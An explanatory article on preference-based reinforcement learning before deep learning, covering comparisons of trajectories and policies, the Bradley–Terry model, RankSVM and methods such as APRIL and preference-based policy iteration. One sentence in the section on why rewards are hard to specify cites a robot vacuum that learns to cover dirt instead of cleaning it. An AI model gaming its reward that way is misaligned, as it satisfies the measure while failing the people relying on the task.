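# Preference-based reinforcement learning before deep learning, and the switch from whole trajectories to short clips

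## Learning what people want from comparisons of behavior

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Normally a programmer writes the rule that assigns the reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead compares two pieces of the agent's behavior and says which is better, and a learning algorithm infers what the person wants from many such answers. The early work, from about 2011, dealt mostly with small control problems and robots. In 2017 researchers used the idea to train deep neural networks.

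### The basic terms, with a robot in a corridor

Suppose a wheeled robot is in a corridor of five floor tiles, with a charging dock on tile 5. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, which for this robot is the number of the tile under it. (When the agent's sensors detect only part of the state, researchers call what they detect an observation.) An *action* is a move the agent can make at a given time step, here rolling one tile forward or one tile back. A *policy*, such as "always roll forward," is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Running a policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, the full record of states and actions: tile 1, forward, tile 2, forward, and so on up to the dock. A *segment* is any stretch of consecutive steps from a trajectory.

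A *reward* is a number for a single step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory. Suppose the programmer gives the robot +10 for the step that reaches the dock and −1 for every other step. A robot that starts on tile 1 and rolls straight to the dock takes four steps and gets a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7. If it first rolls forward and back, it takes six steps and gets a return of 5.

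Many formulations also *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step that passes. With γ = 0.9, the straight run is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58, and the dithering run about 1.81. Discounting favors early rewards and keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. The sum over a segment is its *partial return*. Without discounting, steps two and three have a partial return of −2 in both runs, although in the dithering run they only take the robot back to tile 1 and forward again.

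### Why some researchers gave up rewards and demonstrations

The corridor reward took one line to write, but most rewards are harder. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons. First, an agent may get the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may learn to cover the dirt up. Second, the reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent toward it, and experimenters find it hard to balance the two. Third, some outcomes ought to carry an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms, so someone has to make up a finite number. In a 2009 formulation of cancer treatment, Zhao and colleagues set the reward for the patient's death at −60. Fourth, when a task has several goals, the programmer has to specify how much each counts relative to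 the others, which nobody may know. Small changes in any of these numbers can produce very different behavior.

One way around this is to show the agent what to do. In imitation learning, the agent copies an expert's demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses the demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain the expert's behavior. Both need an expert who can perform the task, but people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own.

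Both approaches fail in swarm robotics, where large numbers of small and possibly unreliable robots do a job together. This led Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) to try comparisons in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. The goal belongs to the swarm as a whole, so nobody knows what reward an individual robot should get for an individual step. They liken the problem to designing an ant's behavior so that the colony achieves a given task. The expert can't demonstrate the behavior either, because she "can hardly impersonate the swarm robot" and usually doesn't know the right behavior in advance. Simulation helps little, because the computation it requires grows faster than the size of the swarm and real robots vary within manufacturing tolerances. But the expert can still watch two runs and say which was more appropriate.

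The 2011 experiments were much smaller than the swarm problem that motivated them. One had a single robot search for a target in a maze, and the other had two robots synchronize their movements. The swarm example is therefore better read as a reason to ask people for comparisons than as a demonstration that doing so worked. The argument does not depend on swarms, though. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) starts from the same gap between recognizing a behavior and producing it, but for complex robots and simulated characters.

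Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, holds that people usually find qualitative feedback easier to give than numbers, and points out that a preference has no scale, so nobody has to decide what each score means. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, report only that people found comparisons easier than scores in some domains. Scores carry more information in principle, but Wirth and his coauthors on the survey doubted whether experts could transmit the extra information reliably, and called for more experiments with people to find out. Comparisons are noisy too, and Wirth concludes in his thesis that noise is the most substantial problem with human preferences.

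### What a person can compare

Wirth and colleagues sort the questions a judge can be asked into comparisons of actions, states and trajectories. Comparisons of segments and of whole policies deserve separate treatment because they require a different kind of judgment. The learner generally has to work out whatever the judge does not.

In the first kind of comparison, a person considers one state and says which of two actions is better there, such as moving forward or back on tile 3. These answers give the learner nearly everything it needs, since a policy that picks the preferred action in every state is already the best one. The learner only has to generalize to states nobody asked about. But the judgment is demanding, because the person has to foresee where each action leads many steps later and know that she is meant to do so. If she judges only the immediate effect, her answers hold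 for one state at a time, and the learner cannot weigh a small gain in one state against a loss in another. Cheng and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, ranked actions using rollouts. The program takes each action, follows a fixed policy from there on, and compares the resulting trajectories. A judge who sees rollouts can assess samples of what actually follows each action instead of having to imagine the best possible future.

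Comparing states (is it better to be on tile 4 or tile 2?) relates distant parts of the environment, so the learner gets more information from each answer. The person still has to estimate what will follow from each state, and the learner needs a model of which actions lead to which states before it can turn the answers into a policy. Short-term judgments are a problem here too, because they don't establish whether one visit to an excellent state is better than several visits to a good one.

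With whole trajectories, the person no longer has to predict anything. She sees how two runs turned out, such as a jerky approach to the dock and a smooth one, and picks the one she prefers. Wirth and colleagues call this "arguably the least demanding" kind of preference for the expert, and it was the most widely used. The learner, however, must then do *credit assignment*, which means working out which parts of a run led to the person's judgment of the whole. One answer about two runs of a thousand steps each does not show which steps mattered. Credit assignment gets harder when the runs start from different states, because the person may have preferred the luckier starting point. Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs. But their survey also covers the system of Christiano and colleagues, who used comparisons between segments that generally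 began in different states and reported that the method coped.

In a segment comparison, the person sees only a piece of each run. Wilson and colleagues thought pairs of short demonstrations "an intuitive and manageable object" for experts. The person has less to watch, and the learner has fewer steps to divide the credit among. But the person has to judge each piece without seeing what came before or after. Formally, a segment is just a short trajectory, which is why the survey has no separate heading for it; even a comparison of two actions counts as a comparison of trajectories one step long. Still, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a preference between two whole trajectories need not hold for their parts, because nobody knows how the missing steps affected the judgment.

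The goal is ultimately to rank policies, but they are the only item on this list that a person cannot observe directly; she can only watch their runs. If neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, a single run from a given starting state shows everything the policy does from there, so comparing policies amounts to comparing trajectories. Otherwise, one run may be unrepresentative. In work from 2013 and 2014, Busa-Fekete and colleagues estimated how often the runs of one policy beat the runs of another. This takes many comparisons, and each new pair of policies needs new ones. The majority preferences can also form a cycle, with policy A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, in which case there is no best policy.

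### From choices to numbers

A learner that is to make use of inconsistent answers needs a *preference model*, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one behavior to another. The best known is the Bradley–Terry model. Give each of two items a *utility*, a number for how much the person likes it, and write these as u1 and u2. Then

P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(u2 − u1)).

Suppose a person's utility for each corridor run equals its return, 7 for the straight run and 5 for the dithering one. She would then prefer the straight run with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88, and pick the dithering run about one time in eight.

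The formula uses only the difference between the utilities, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and comparisons can never show how much someone likes either run in absolute terms. Stretching the scale does change the probabilities. With utilities of 70 and 50, the person would almost never choose the dithering run. The spread of the utilities therefore reflects both how consistently someone chooses and how much she cares. A learner works backward from the recorded choices, looking for the utilities that make those choices most probable.

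The model is much older than machine learning. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Zermelo documented it in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Thompson and Singh showed in 1967 that the same formula follows if a judge's momentary impression of each item fluctuates according to an extreme value distribution. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) lists other uses of paired comparisons. Researchers have used them to rank chess players, sports teams and consumer products, and biologists have used them to study dominance among animals. Christiano and colleagues explain the model using chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

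The formula assumes that a single number can capture how much a person likes a behavior, which is true only if she can compare every pair of behaviors. Someone who cares about both speed and safety may find a fast, risky run and a slow, careful one incomparable, and then no single scale represents her preferences.

### A utility for the whole run or a reward for each step

The formula doesn't specify what the numbers are attached to, and the methods of these years differed on this. Some learned a utility for whole trajectories. The designer describes each run by a few features, for the corridor robot perhaps the run's length and the number of times the robot changed direction, and the learner fits a weight to each feature. It can then score runs that nobody has judged and search for a policy whose runs score well, without determining which step deserved the credit. The drawback is that the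 search ignores how a run unfolds in time. Wirth and colleagues note that direct searches of this kind tend to need many runs and typically suit policies with fewer than a hundred adjustable parameters.

The alternative is to learn a reward for single steps so that the summed rewards agree with the person's choices. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximize this reward. The learned reward also does not depend on how the environment responds to actions, so it is easier to reuse in another setting.

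This option requires the merit of a step to depend only on the current state and action, a condition called the Markov property. People's preferences can easily violate it. Suppose someone dislikes changes of direction. In the straight run, the robot's first move is to roll forward from tile 1. In the dithering run, it makes that move twice, and the second time is a reversal. The state and action are the same each time, so a reward defined on them can't penalize the reversal without penalizing the other forward moves from tile 1 equally. A utility for the whole run can include reversals among its features. Wirth and colleagues attribute such failures to the person knowing more about the situation than the agent's state description contains.

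### The field from 2011 to 2017

Two of the founding papers appeared at the same European machine learning conference in 2011. Akrour and colleagues had an expert rank demonstrated policies, and Cheng and colleagues ranked actions. In 2012 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag added active querying in *APRIL*, choosing each new demonstration by how useful the expert's answer was likely to be. Their method learned competent policies on two standard test problems from a couple of dozen rankings. Wilson and colleagues published their method based on short snippets the same year. By 2015 Kupcsik and colleagues had used preferences to teach a real robot arm to hand a bottle to a person. In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained deep networks on people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Wirth and colleagues included the new system in their survey that December, and wrote that it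 scaled much better but required a large number of preferences.

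## Comparing whole trajectories and whole policies

In most methods published between 2011 and 2016, a judge compares two complete runs, but the learner needs a ranking of the policies that produced them. When chance affects the runs, turning these comparisons into a ranking of policies requires choosing a rule, and that choice can determine which policy ranks first.

### From ranking runs to ranking policies

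A policy can produce different trajectories on different runs. Standard reinforcement learning gives each trajectory a number, its return, and compares policies by their average return. In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues also averaged over runs, but they replaced the return with a utility learned from comparisons, so a policy's value is the average utility of its trajectories.

In *Preference-based reinforcement learning: a formal framework and a policy iteration algorithm*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) tried to do without the numbers. Their judge says only whether one trajectory is at least as good as another, and may find some pairs incomparable. They ranked policies by *stochastic dominance*. Policy 1 dominates policy 2 if, for every possible trajectory, policy 1 is at least as likely as policy 2 to produce one at least that good.

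Suppose the corridor robot's runs come in four kinds, and its owner cannot decide between a slow, smooth run and a fast, jerky one. With probabilities from an example by Fürnkranz and colleagues, the calculation looks like this:

| Kind of run | Chance, policy 1 | Chance, policy 2 | Chance of a run at least this good, policy 1 | Chance of a run at least this good, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
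| Fast and smooth (best) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Slow and smooth | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fast and jerky | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Never reaches the dock (worst) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Policy 1 dominates, although nobody has put a number on any run.

Often, though, neither policy dominates. For example, a steady policy might always produce runs with a utility of 5, while a reckless one produces runs with a utility of 7 60% of the time and −50 the other 40%. The reckless policy is more likely to produce a run worth at least 7, and the steady one is more likely to produce a run worth at least 5, so neither dominates. The steady policy has the higher average utility, 5 compared with −15.8. But if we compare one run from each policy, the reckless one wins 60% of the time. The judge ranks individual runs the same way under all three rules. The rules differ in how much weight they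 give to a disastrous run, and a judge who says only "better" or "worse" gives no information about that weight.

Akrour and colleagues largely set this problem aside in their 2011 paper. They considered only policies that always take the same action in the same situation, and used one demonstration to represent each policy. They noted that the robot's starting position could make a demonstration misleading, and suggested ignoring the first steps of each run to reduce the effect.

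### Preference-based policy learning

The 2011 method, preference-based policy learning, is a loop. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, a program fits a formula to her ranking, and the robot uses the formula to search for the next policy to demonstrate.

The loop needs two policies to start from. Random policies mostly behave in uninteresting ways that are hard to rank, so the program generates a batch of them and chooses the one whose run takes the robot through the widest variety of situations, as measured by the robot's sensors. It then adds the policy whose run has least in common with the first, and the expert ranks the two.

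From then on, each round begins with a demonstration of fixed length. In the robot experiments, a policy was a 121-weight neural network that turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into two motor speeds. The expert watches the run and places the policy in an archive of everything she has seen so far. She gives no scores and does not say which part of a run she liked. A complete ranking of t policies contains t(t − 1)/2 ordered pairs, so ten demonstrations provide 45.

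The program then fits what Akrour and colleagues call a policy return estimate, a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spends in different sensor and motor situations. It chooses the weights that best reproduce the expert's ranking. Because the estimate uses only the robot's log, it can score runs that nobody watches.

The method saves the expert's time by testing most policies without her. To find the next policy, the program uses an *evolution strategy*, a form of trial and error. It makes seven randomly altered copies of the best policy so far, runs each of them, and keeps the one with the highest score. In the maze experiment below, it did this ten times before showing the expert anything, so there were about 70 unwatched runs for each one she saw.

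The search score also includes a novelty bonus. The fitted estimate gives zero weight to situations the robot has never been in, so on its own it would never draw the search toward new behavior. The bonus measures how much a candidate differs from the most similar policy in the archive. The program increases the bonus's weight after a demonstration that improves on earlier ones and reduces it after a failure.

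Akrour and colleagues proved that the loop converges for one artificial problem, called RiverSwim. The agent starts at the left end of a chain of N states and has to reach the right end, and the expert prefers whichever policy gets farther. Each time the program alters its best policy, the chance that the new policy gets exactly one state farther is at least 1/(eN), or about 1 in 27 for a chain of ten states. The selection rule then picks that policy for demonstration. The proof relies on each improvement being one small change away from the last, which may not be true of a robot's behavior.

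Akrour and colleagues then tested the method in simulation. In the first robot task, a robot had to cross a maze to a target zone on the far side. Its sensors reached only 6 centimeters, so it couldn't distinguish between places far from a wall. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and a robot following a correct route needed about 1,000. Over 41 repetitions of the experiment, the robot first reached the zone after an average of 39 demonstrations. When they ran the same kind of search without the learned estimate, sending every candidate to the expert, it took 140 demonstrations.

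In the second task, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together. Most policies let the robots wander apart, so good examples were rare. Here the learned estimate reduced the number of demonstrations by a factor of about 10. Choosing the first two policies carefully made little difference in either task after the first few rounds.

Akrour and colleagues also tried searching for novelty alone. On a 4-by-4 grid, this found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, compared with 30 for the full method. In both robot tasks, it did worse than showing the expert every candidate. They suggest that novelty search may not scale well to larger spaces of policies.

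These results support the claim that a formula fitted to a few dozen rankings can filter out unpromising policies before the expert sees them. The expert in all of these experiments was a program, so they do not show how well the method works with human rankings.

### Ranking actions by comparing what follows them

The rollout method of Cheng and colleagues ranked actions instead of policies. Fürnkranz and colleagues expanded the work in their 2012 article.

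They built on approximate policy iteration, a method from Lagoudakis and Parr (2003). It samples states and tries every action in each, following the current policy to the end of the run after each action. It repeats this many times and averages the returns for each action. If one action does significantly better than all the others, the state and that action become a training example for a classifier, which then serves as the next policy. But many states have no clear winner. If steering hard left and steering gently left work equally well, the state yields no training example, even if both are far better than steering right.

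Preference-based policy iteration compares the actions two at a time and keeps every clear result. In the steering example, it would record that each left turn beats the right turn. For each pair of actions, the program trains a model that predicts which is better in a given state. The new policy takes the action that the models predict to be better in the most pairs. The program repeats the procedure with each new policy until the policy stops improving.

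Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the new method on two standard control problems. In one, a cart had to keep a pole balanced for more than 1,000 steps. In the other, mountain car, an underpowered car had to get out of a steep valley in fewer than 75 steps by rocking back and forth. They varied the number of available actions from 3 to 17, because a single best action is harder to identify when there are many similar ones. With nine actions, the older method could learn from 27% of the sampled states in the pole task and 15% in the car task, while the new method could use 78% and 54%. As the number of actions grew, the older method's best success rate fell, while the new method's stayed about the same.

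The comparisons in these two tasks came from ordinary numerical rewards. One action counted as better than another if its rollouts had a significantly higher average return. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can make fuller use of rollouts, but not that comparisons can replace a reward.

For that, Fürnkranz and colleagues used the simulated cancer treatment in which Zhao and colleagues had set the reward for death at −60. Two numbers describe the patient: tumor size and the toxicity caused by chemotherapy. Each month the policy chooses a dose. A high dose shrinks the tumor but raises toxicity, and the risk of death grows with the sum of tumor size and toxicity. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the reward with a rule for comparing six-month treatments. A treatment that the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies, and two fatal treatments are incomparable.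 If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if its highest toxicity and final tumor size are both no greater than the other's. Otherwise they are incomparable.

For every pair of doses in a given state, the program simulated ten pairs of treatments and recorded a preference only if one dose won significantly more often. After training on 1,000 simulated patients, Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the policy on 200 new ones. The policy had a lower death rate than any of four constant doses or a random choice of dose. No random mixture of the constant doses matched its combination of toxicity and tumor size.

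The method requires a simulator, because the program must be able to place the agent in any chosen state and restart it there repeatedly. Fürnkranz and colleagues call this a strong prerequisite, and Akrour and colleagues were trying to avoid it for robot swarms. The method also needs many comparisons. Four doses make six pairs, so ten comparisons per pair come to 60 for a single state. A program that applies a fixed rule can do this easily, but a person could not do it for hundreds of states.

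### Racing policies against each other

Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) returned to ranking policies, but did so by comparing individual runs of one policy with runs of another. They also used an evolution strategy, which creates a group of candidate policies, keeps the best few, and varies those to create the next group. They observed that this kind of search only requires knowing which candidates are best, not their average returns, and that comparisons can establish this.

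To compare policies X and Y, the program runs each of them n times and pairs every run of X with every run of Y. The estimated chance that X beats Y is then

(pairs that X wins + half the undecided pairs) / n².

Ten runs of each policy provide 100 pairs, but because these pairs come from only 20 runs, the estimate is less reliable than one from 100 independent comparisons. The program calculates a margin of error around the estimate and treats the comparison as decided once the whole range lies above or below one half. It stops running candidates when further runs can no longer affect the selection, which is why the method is called racing. Finally, it ranks the candidates by how many others they beat, which gives a usable order even if the majority preferences form a cycle.

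Busa-Fekete and colleagues used the cancer problem to compare preference-based methods with methods that learned from Zhao's numerical reward. The preference-based methods kept more patients alive when training was limited to fewer than about 4,000 simulated treatments. In a second version of the problem, with a lower risk of death, the preference-based methods collected no more reward than constant or random doses but had the best survival rates. Busa-Fekete and colleagues took this as a sign that the reward did not express the real objective. That is plausible, but the comparison rule gave survival absolute priority while the reward traded it off against other things, so each method did well on the objective it was given.

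Racing is also an example of how these methods could require far more comparisons than a person could make. The experiments used groups of seven candidate policies, which gives 21 pairs. At ten runs per policy, one generation takes up to 2,100 comparisons of complete treatments.

### Working out which steps earned the judgment

Wirth says preferences are difficult to use when an agent makes a sequence of decisions because of credit assignment. Preference-based policy learning avoids dividing credit among actions by scoring whole runs. Preference-based policy iteration starts both rollouts from the same state, with different first actions and the same policy afterward. Over enough repetitions, any consistent difference must come from the first action. The method requires being able to restart the agent at will.

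Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) tried to assign credit using only judgments of complete trajectories. Their method, every-visit preference Monte Carlo (*EPMC*), applies the feedback on a complete trajectory to the state-action pairs along it. From comparisons, it estimates only the difference between the *Q-values* of two actions in the same state. An action's Q-value in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

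Suppose the owner prefers the straight run down the corridor to the one in which the robot rolls forward, back and forward again. The move back from tile 2 occurs only in the losing run, while the move forward from tile 2 occurs once in each. One comparison is weak evidence because it counts against every move in the losing run, including good moves that follow the mistake. Over many comparisons, however, a harmful action should turn up more often in losing runs than its alternatives do. Wirth and Fürnkranz tested the method on the mountain car, a pole-balancing task and the acrobot, a two-jointed arm that must swing itself upward. The method learned somewhat more slowly than SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm with access to numerical rewards, but its final policies were almost as good or better.

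Three years later, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used comparisons of whole trajectories to infer a reward for each state. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state. The total for a run is then the same weighted sum applied to the run's feature totals. If w stands for the weights and ψ for the totals, a preference for run A over run B means

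w · (ψ(A) − ψ(B)) > 0.

In the corridor example, suppose the features record only which tile the robot is on, and there is no discounting. The straight run passes through tiles 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the dithering run passes through tiles 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the dithering run differs only in its extra visits to tiles 1 and 2. The inequality from preferring the straight run therefore implies that the rewards for tiles 1 and 2 add up to less than zero. It does not show which of the two is negative, and it does not constrain the rewards for tiles 3 to 5, including the dock. Other comparisons are needed to narrow down the rewards.

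The program looks for weights that fit all the inequalities and passes the resulting reward to a reinforcement learning algorithm. That algorithm improves the policy in limited steps and produces ten new runs, from which the program draws the next preference query. One query per round was enough to make progress on four simulated tasks. On the acrobot, the median score after 15 rounds was −211.3, compared with −385.2 for EPMC under the same conditions (closer to zero is better).

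The acrobot task also showed a problem with judging only complete runs. Preferences depended on how many steps the arm needed to reach its goal, and an arm that moves at random rarely reaches it within the 500 steps of a run. If both runs fail, the judge can't prefer either, even if one was more promising. Wirth and colleagues therefore had to make sure that every trial produced at least one usable preference in its first three rounds.

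### What the simulated experts were judging

A simulated expert answered the questions in all the experiments described above, following a rule written in advance. Akrour and colleagues give reproducibility as the reason in APRIL, but the number of demonstrations to be judged may have been another. The maze experiment was repeated 41 times with an average of 39 demonstrations, which makes about 1,600 demonstrations of 2,000 steps each. The version without the learned estimate took more than 5,700. A program can judge this many without tiring or forgetting how a run began, and it never contradicts itself. The reported numbers of demonstrations therefore apply to learning from a perfectly consistent judge.

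The rules were as follows:

| Task | Which run the program preferred | What decided the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Maze (preference-based policy learning) | The one that reached the target sooner, or else came closer to it; a tie if the difference was under 50 steps or 50 units of distance | Time of arrival, or the closest approach |
| Two robots (preference-based policy learning) | The one that explored more distinct tiles while the robots were close together | A count over the whole run |
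| Cancer treatment, 6 months (policy iteration and racing) | The one the patient survived, then the one with lower peak toxicity and a smaller final tumor | The worst moment and the end |
| Cancer treatment, 12 months (APRIL) | The one with the smaller sum of tumor size and toxicity after 12 months | The end |
| Mountain car (APRIL) | The one that reached the hilltop sooner, or else came closer to it at some point in 1,000 steps | Time of arrival, or the closest approach |
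| Grid world, bicycle and pendulum (Wirth and colleagues, 2016) | The one with the higher sum of rewards | Every step |

With most of these rules, it made sense to show the judge the whole run. The two exploring robots may cover 20 tiles in each of two segments, but if these are the same 20 tiles, the second segment adds nothing to the count, and a judge can only know this by seeing both. In the mountain car task, the car has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum, so a segment from that part of a good run shows it driving away from its goal. A judge also has to see the whole run to know when the car came closest to the hilltop.

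The cancer model makes the point with numbers. In the version of the model given by Fürnkranz and colleagues, the levels change each month as follows, for as long as there is a tumor:

new tumor size = tumor size + 0.15 × toxicity − 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

new toxicity = toxicity + 0.1 × tumor size + 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

(The products with 0.15 and 0.1 use the starting level if it is higher than the current one.) When the two are added, the dose cancels out. APRIL's starting patient has a tumor of size 1.3 and no toxicity. Without random noise or the risk of death, the sum that APRIL's expert looks at is 1.43 after one month, whether the dose is a moderate 0.5 or the maximum of 1. A judge who saw only that month and applied the same rule would have no reason to prefer either dose.

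After three months, the judge would wrongly prefer the moderate dose. The maximum dose has eliminated the tumor but raised toxicity to 2.19, so the sum is also 2.19, compared with about 1.75 for the moderate dose. But a tumor that has disappeared does not return in this model, so the first patient can stop taking the drug. Toxicity then falls to zero by the eighth month and stays there, while the patient who continues on the moderate dose ends the year with a sum of about 4.75.

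The same example can also be used to argue against showing the whole run. If only the levels in month 12 matter, the judge needs to see only those figures. But it is hard to know in advance which part of a run to show. The case for whole runs is even weaker for the tasks in the last row of the table, where the total is the sum of what happens at each step, so a segment shows its own contribution to the total.

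Researchers took these rules mostly from the goals of standard test problems and did not base them on observations of people. Many of those problems define success by where the agent ends up, so an expert who follows such a rule needs to see the whole run, or at least its end. A person might react to something else, and Akrour and colleagues themselves suspected that an expert might like or dislike a run because of a fragment of it.

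The 2012 article by Fürnkranz and colleagues contains one example of real human judgments, although they used it only to motivate their method. Chess commentators mark individual moves with symbols that range from "blunder" to "excellent move," and use separate symbols to show which side stands better in a position. Fürnkranz and colleagues read the mark on a position as a judgment of the whole sequence of moves that led to it, and the mark on a move as a judgment of what can be expected from there on. The two judgments often agree, but not always. For example, an excellent move may be the only one that prevents immediate defeat but still leave the player in a poor position, while a bad move may miss a checkmate but still leave the player comfortably ahead.

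## Describing a trajectory by a small set of features

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so two dozen answers, about as many as APRIL needed, can distinguish at most 2²⁴, or about 17 million, versions of what a person wants. A formula with 121 adjustable numbers has far more possible settings than that, even if each number can only be +1 or −1. Preference-based policy learning ranks each demonstration against all the earlier ones, which gives 45 pairs for ten demonstrations. Those pairs carry at most about 22 bits rather than 45, because there are only 3.6 million ways to rank ten demonstrations.

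With so little information, most researchers fitted a very simple formula, a *linear utility*, which is a weighted sum of the trajectory's features:

U = w · u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Here u stands for the features, not for a utility as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each weight in w is how much the person likes or dislikes having more of one feature, regardless of the others. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues describe linear utilities as the most common approach and warn that non-linear ones may require more preferences.

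### Finding the weights from a ranking

Preference-based policy learning and APRIL both used a ranking support vector machine, or RankSVM, to find the weights. Joachims developed the technique in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) to improve search results by learning from users' clicks.

Requiring only that the preferred run get the higher score is too weak, because many different sets of weights usually meet that requirement, including some that separate the runs by almost nothing. RankSVM asks for a gap of at least 1 and, among the weights that achieve it, chooses the smallest. In full, the program has to

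minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ(A,B)

subject to these conditions for every pair in which the expert preferred A to B:

w · u(A) − w · u(B) ≥ 1 − ξ(A,B) and ξ(A,B) ≥ 0.

The term ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Shrinking the weights while keeping the gap at 1 is equivalent to widening the narrowest gap while keeping the size of the weights fixed, so this is a *maximum-margin* problem. The slack ξ is the amount by which a pair falls short of the gap. It lets the solution override an answer that conflicts with the others, with a penalty of C per unit of slack. Once a pair's gap reaches 1, widening it further does not improve the objective, whereas in a Bradley–Terry fit a wider gap always makes the recorded choice a little more probable.

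In 2011, Akrour and colleagues used one constraint for every pair in the ranking and set C to 1. In APRIL, the expert compared each new demonstration only with the best earlier one, so each answer gave one constraint, and C was 100.

Both methods had many more features than answers from the expert. Akrour and colleagues used this in APRIL to justify assuming that some set of weights satisfies every constraint. But then infinitely many sets do, and the method chooses among them by favoring small weights, not by using the expert's answers.

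### An example with free space and a wall

Suppose a program records the fraction of time a robot spends in free space, against a wall and at its goal. Run A has the features (0.7, 0.3, 0) and run B has (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The robot's owner prefers B.

The features of B minus those of A are (−0.2, −0.2, 0.4). If we allow no slack, the smallest weights that produce a gap of 1 are this difference divided by the sum of its squares, 0.24:

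w ≈ (−0.83, −0.83, 1.67).

(With C = 1, the program would accept a slack of 0.76 and return weights of (−0.2, −0.2, 0.4), which rank all runs the same way.)

The high weight on the goal is reasonable, but the program now penalizes time in harmless free space as much as time hitting the wall. Run B had less of both, by the same amount, so the program could not tell from the comparison which one mattered to the owner. A run with features (0.6, 0, 0.4), which never touches the wall, therefore gets the same score as one with (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which spends 40% of its time there.

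The three fractions add up to 1, so adding the same number to every weight raises all scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking therefore depends on the differences between the weights, not on their signs. The problem is that free space and the wall have the same weight.

Another comparison like the first would not change the weights. For example, if the owner prefers (0.4, 0, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the features differ by the same amounts as before. She needs to compare runs that spend equal time at the goal but different amounts of time against the wall, such as the two with tied scores. If she prefers the one that never touches the wall, the smallest weights that satisfy both comparisons are about (0.42, −2.08, 1.67). The wall now ranks far below free space, and the goal still ranks highest. If she has no preference between the two runs, the equal weights were right.

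*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) automates this kind of repair. The robot identifies the features it still has to learn about from preferences, and it favors queries that compare trajectories differing in those features.

A couple of well-chosen comparisons are enough to set the weights on three features, but the robots in the 2011 experiments had up to 1,000 features. RankSVM's weights are always a combination of the feature differences between the runs it has compared. The maze task took 39 demonstrations on average, which give at most 38 independent differences, so most of the ways two runs could differ don't affect the score.

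Splitting credit evenly is sometimes harmless. In the RiverSwim problem, where the agent has to reach the far end of a chain, suppose the expert prefers a policy that reaches state 5 over one that reaches only state 2. The program gives states 3, 4 and 5 a weight of one third each. All three are on the way to the goal, so the score still guides the search toward it.

### Features built from the robot's own log

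In preference-based policy learning and the later APRIL method, which Akrour and colleagues published in 2012, a program built the features by clustering the robot's own sensor and motor readings. Christiano and colleagues describe Akrour and colleagues' work from 2012 and 2014 as assuming a reward linear in "hand-coded features," but that description fits only part of the 2014 work.

Akrour and colleagues did this because, without a simulator, the program cannot use informative quantities such as the robot's distance from other robots. It can use the robot's own readings, which were ten numbers at each step.

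The program keeps a list of reference readings and compares each new reading with all of them. It measures distance by the largest difference in any one of the ten numbers. If the closest reference is more than ε away (0.45 in the experiments), the program adds the new reading to the list as the center of a new cluster. Each feature of a run is the fraction of steps whose readings fall within ε of one center. When a later run adds a cluster, earlier runs get a value of zero for it, so the expert's old rankings remain usable.

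People still chose the sensors and the value of ε, but nobody had to know which situations mattered for the task. The program represents each cluster as a list of numbers with no name, even if the cluster corresponds to something recognizable, such as driving with a wall on the left. The program would have a "goal" feature like the one in the example only if the robot's readings at the goal were distinctive.

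To test whether these features helped, Akrour and colleagues also fitted a utility directly to the 121 weights of the neural network that controlled the robot. In the maze, this version learned very little and was no faster than sending every candidate to the expert. It failed because a person's preferences concern behavior, and behavior does not vary smoothly with the network's weights. For example, they note that a slight tendency to turn left or right at an obstacle can change everything the robot does afterward. Conversely, swapping two of the network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the behavior, so a linear formula can give different scores to robots that act identically. The number of features does not explain the failure, since there were far fewer weights than there could be clusters.

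The program therefore searched among network weights but scored the resulting behavior. No formula connected the weights to the behavior, so the program could not calculate which small change would improve a policy and relied on trial and error.

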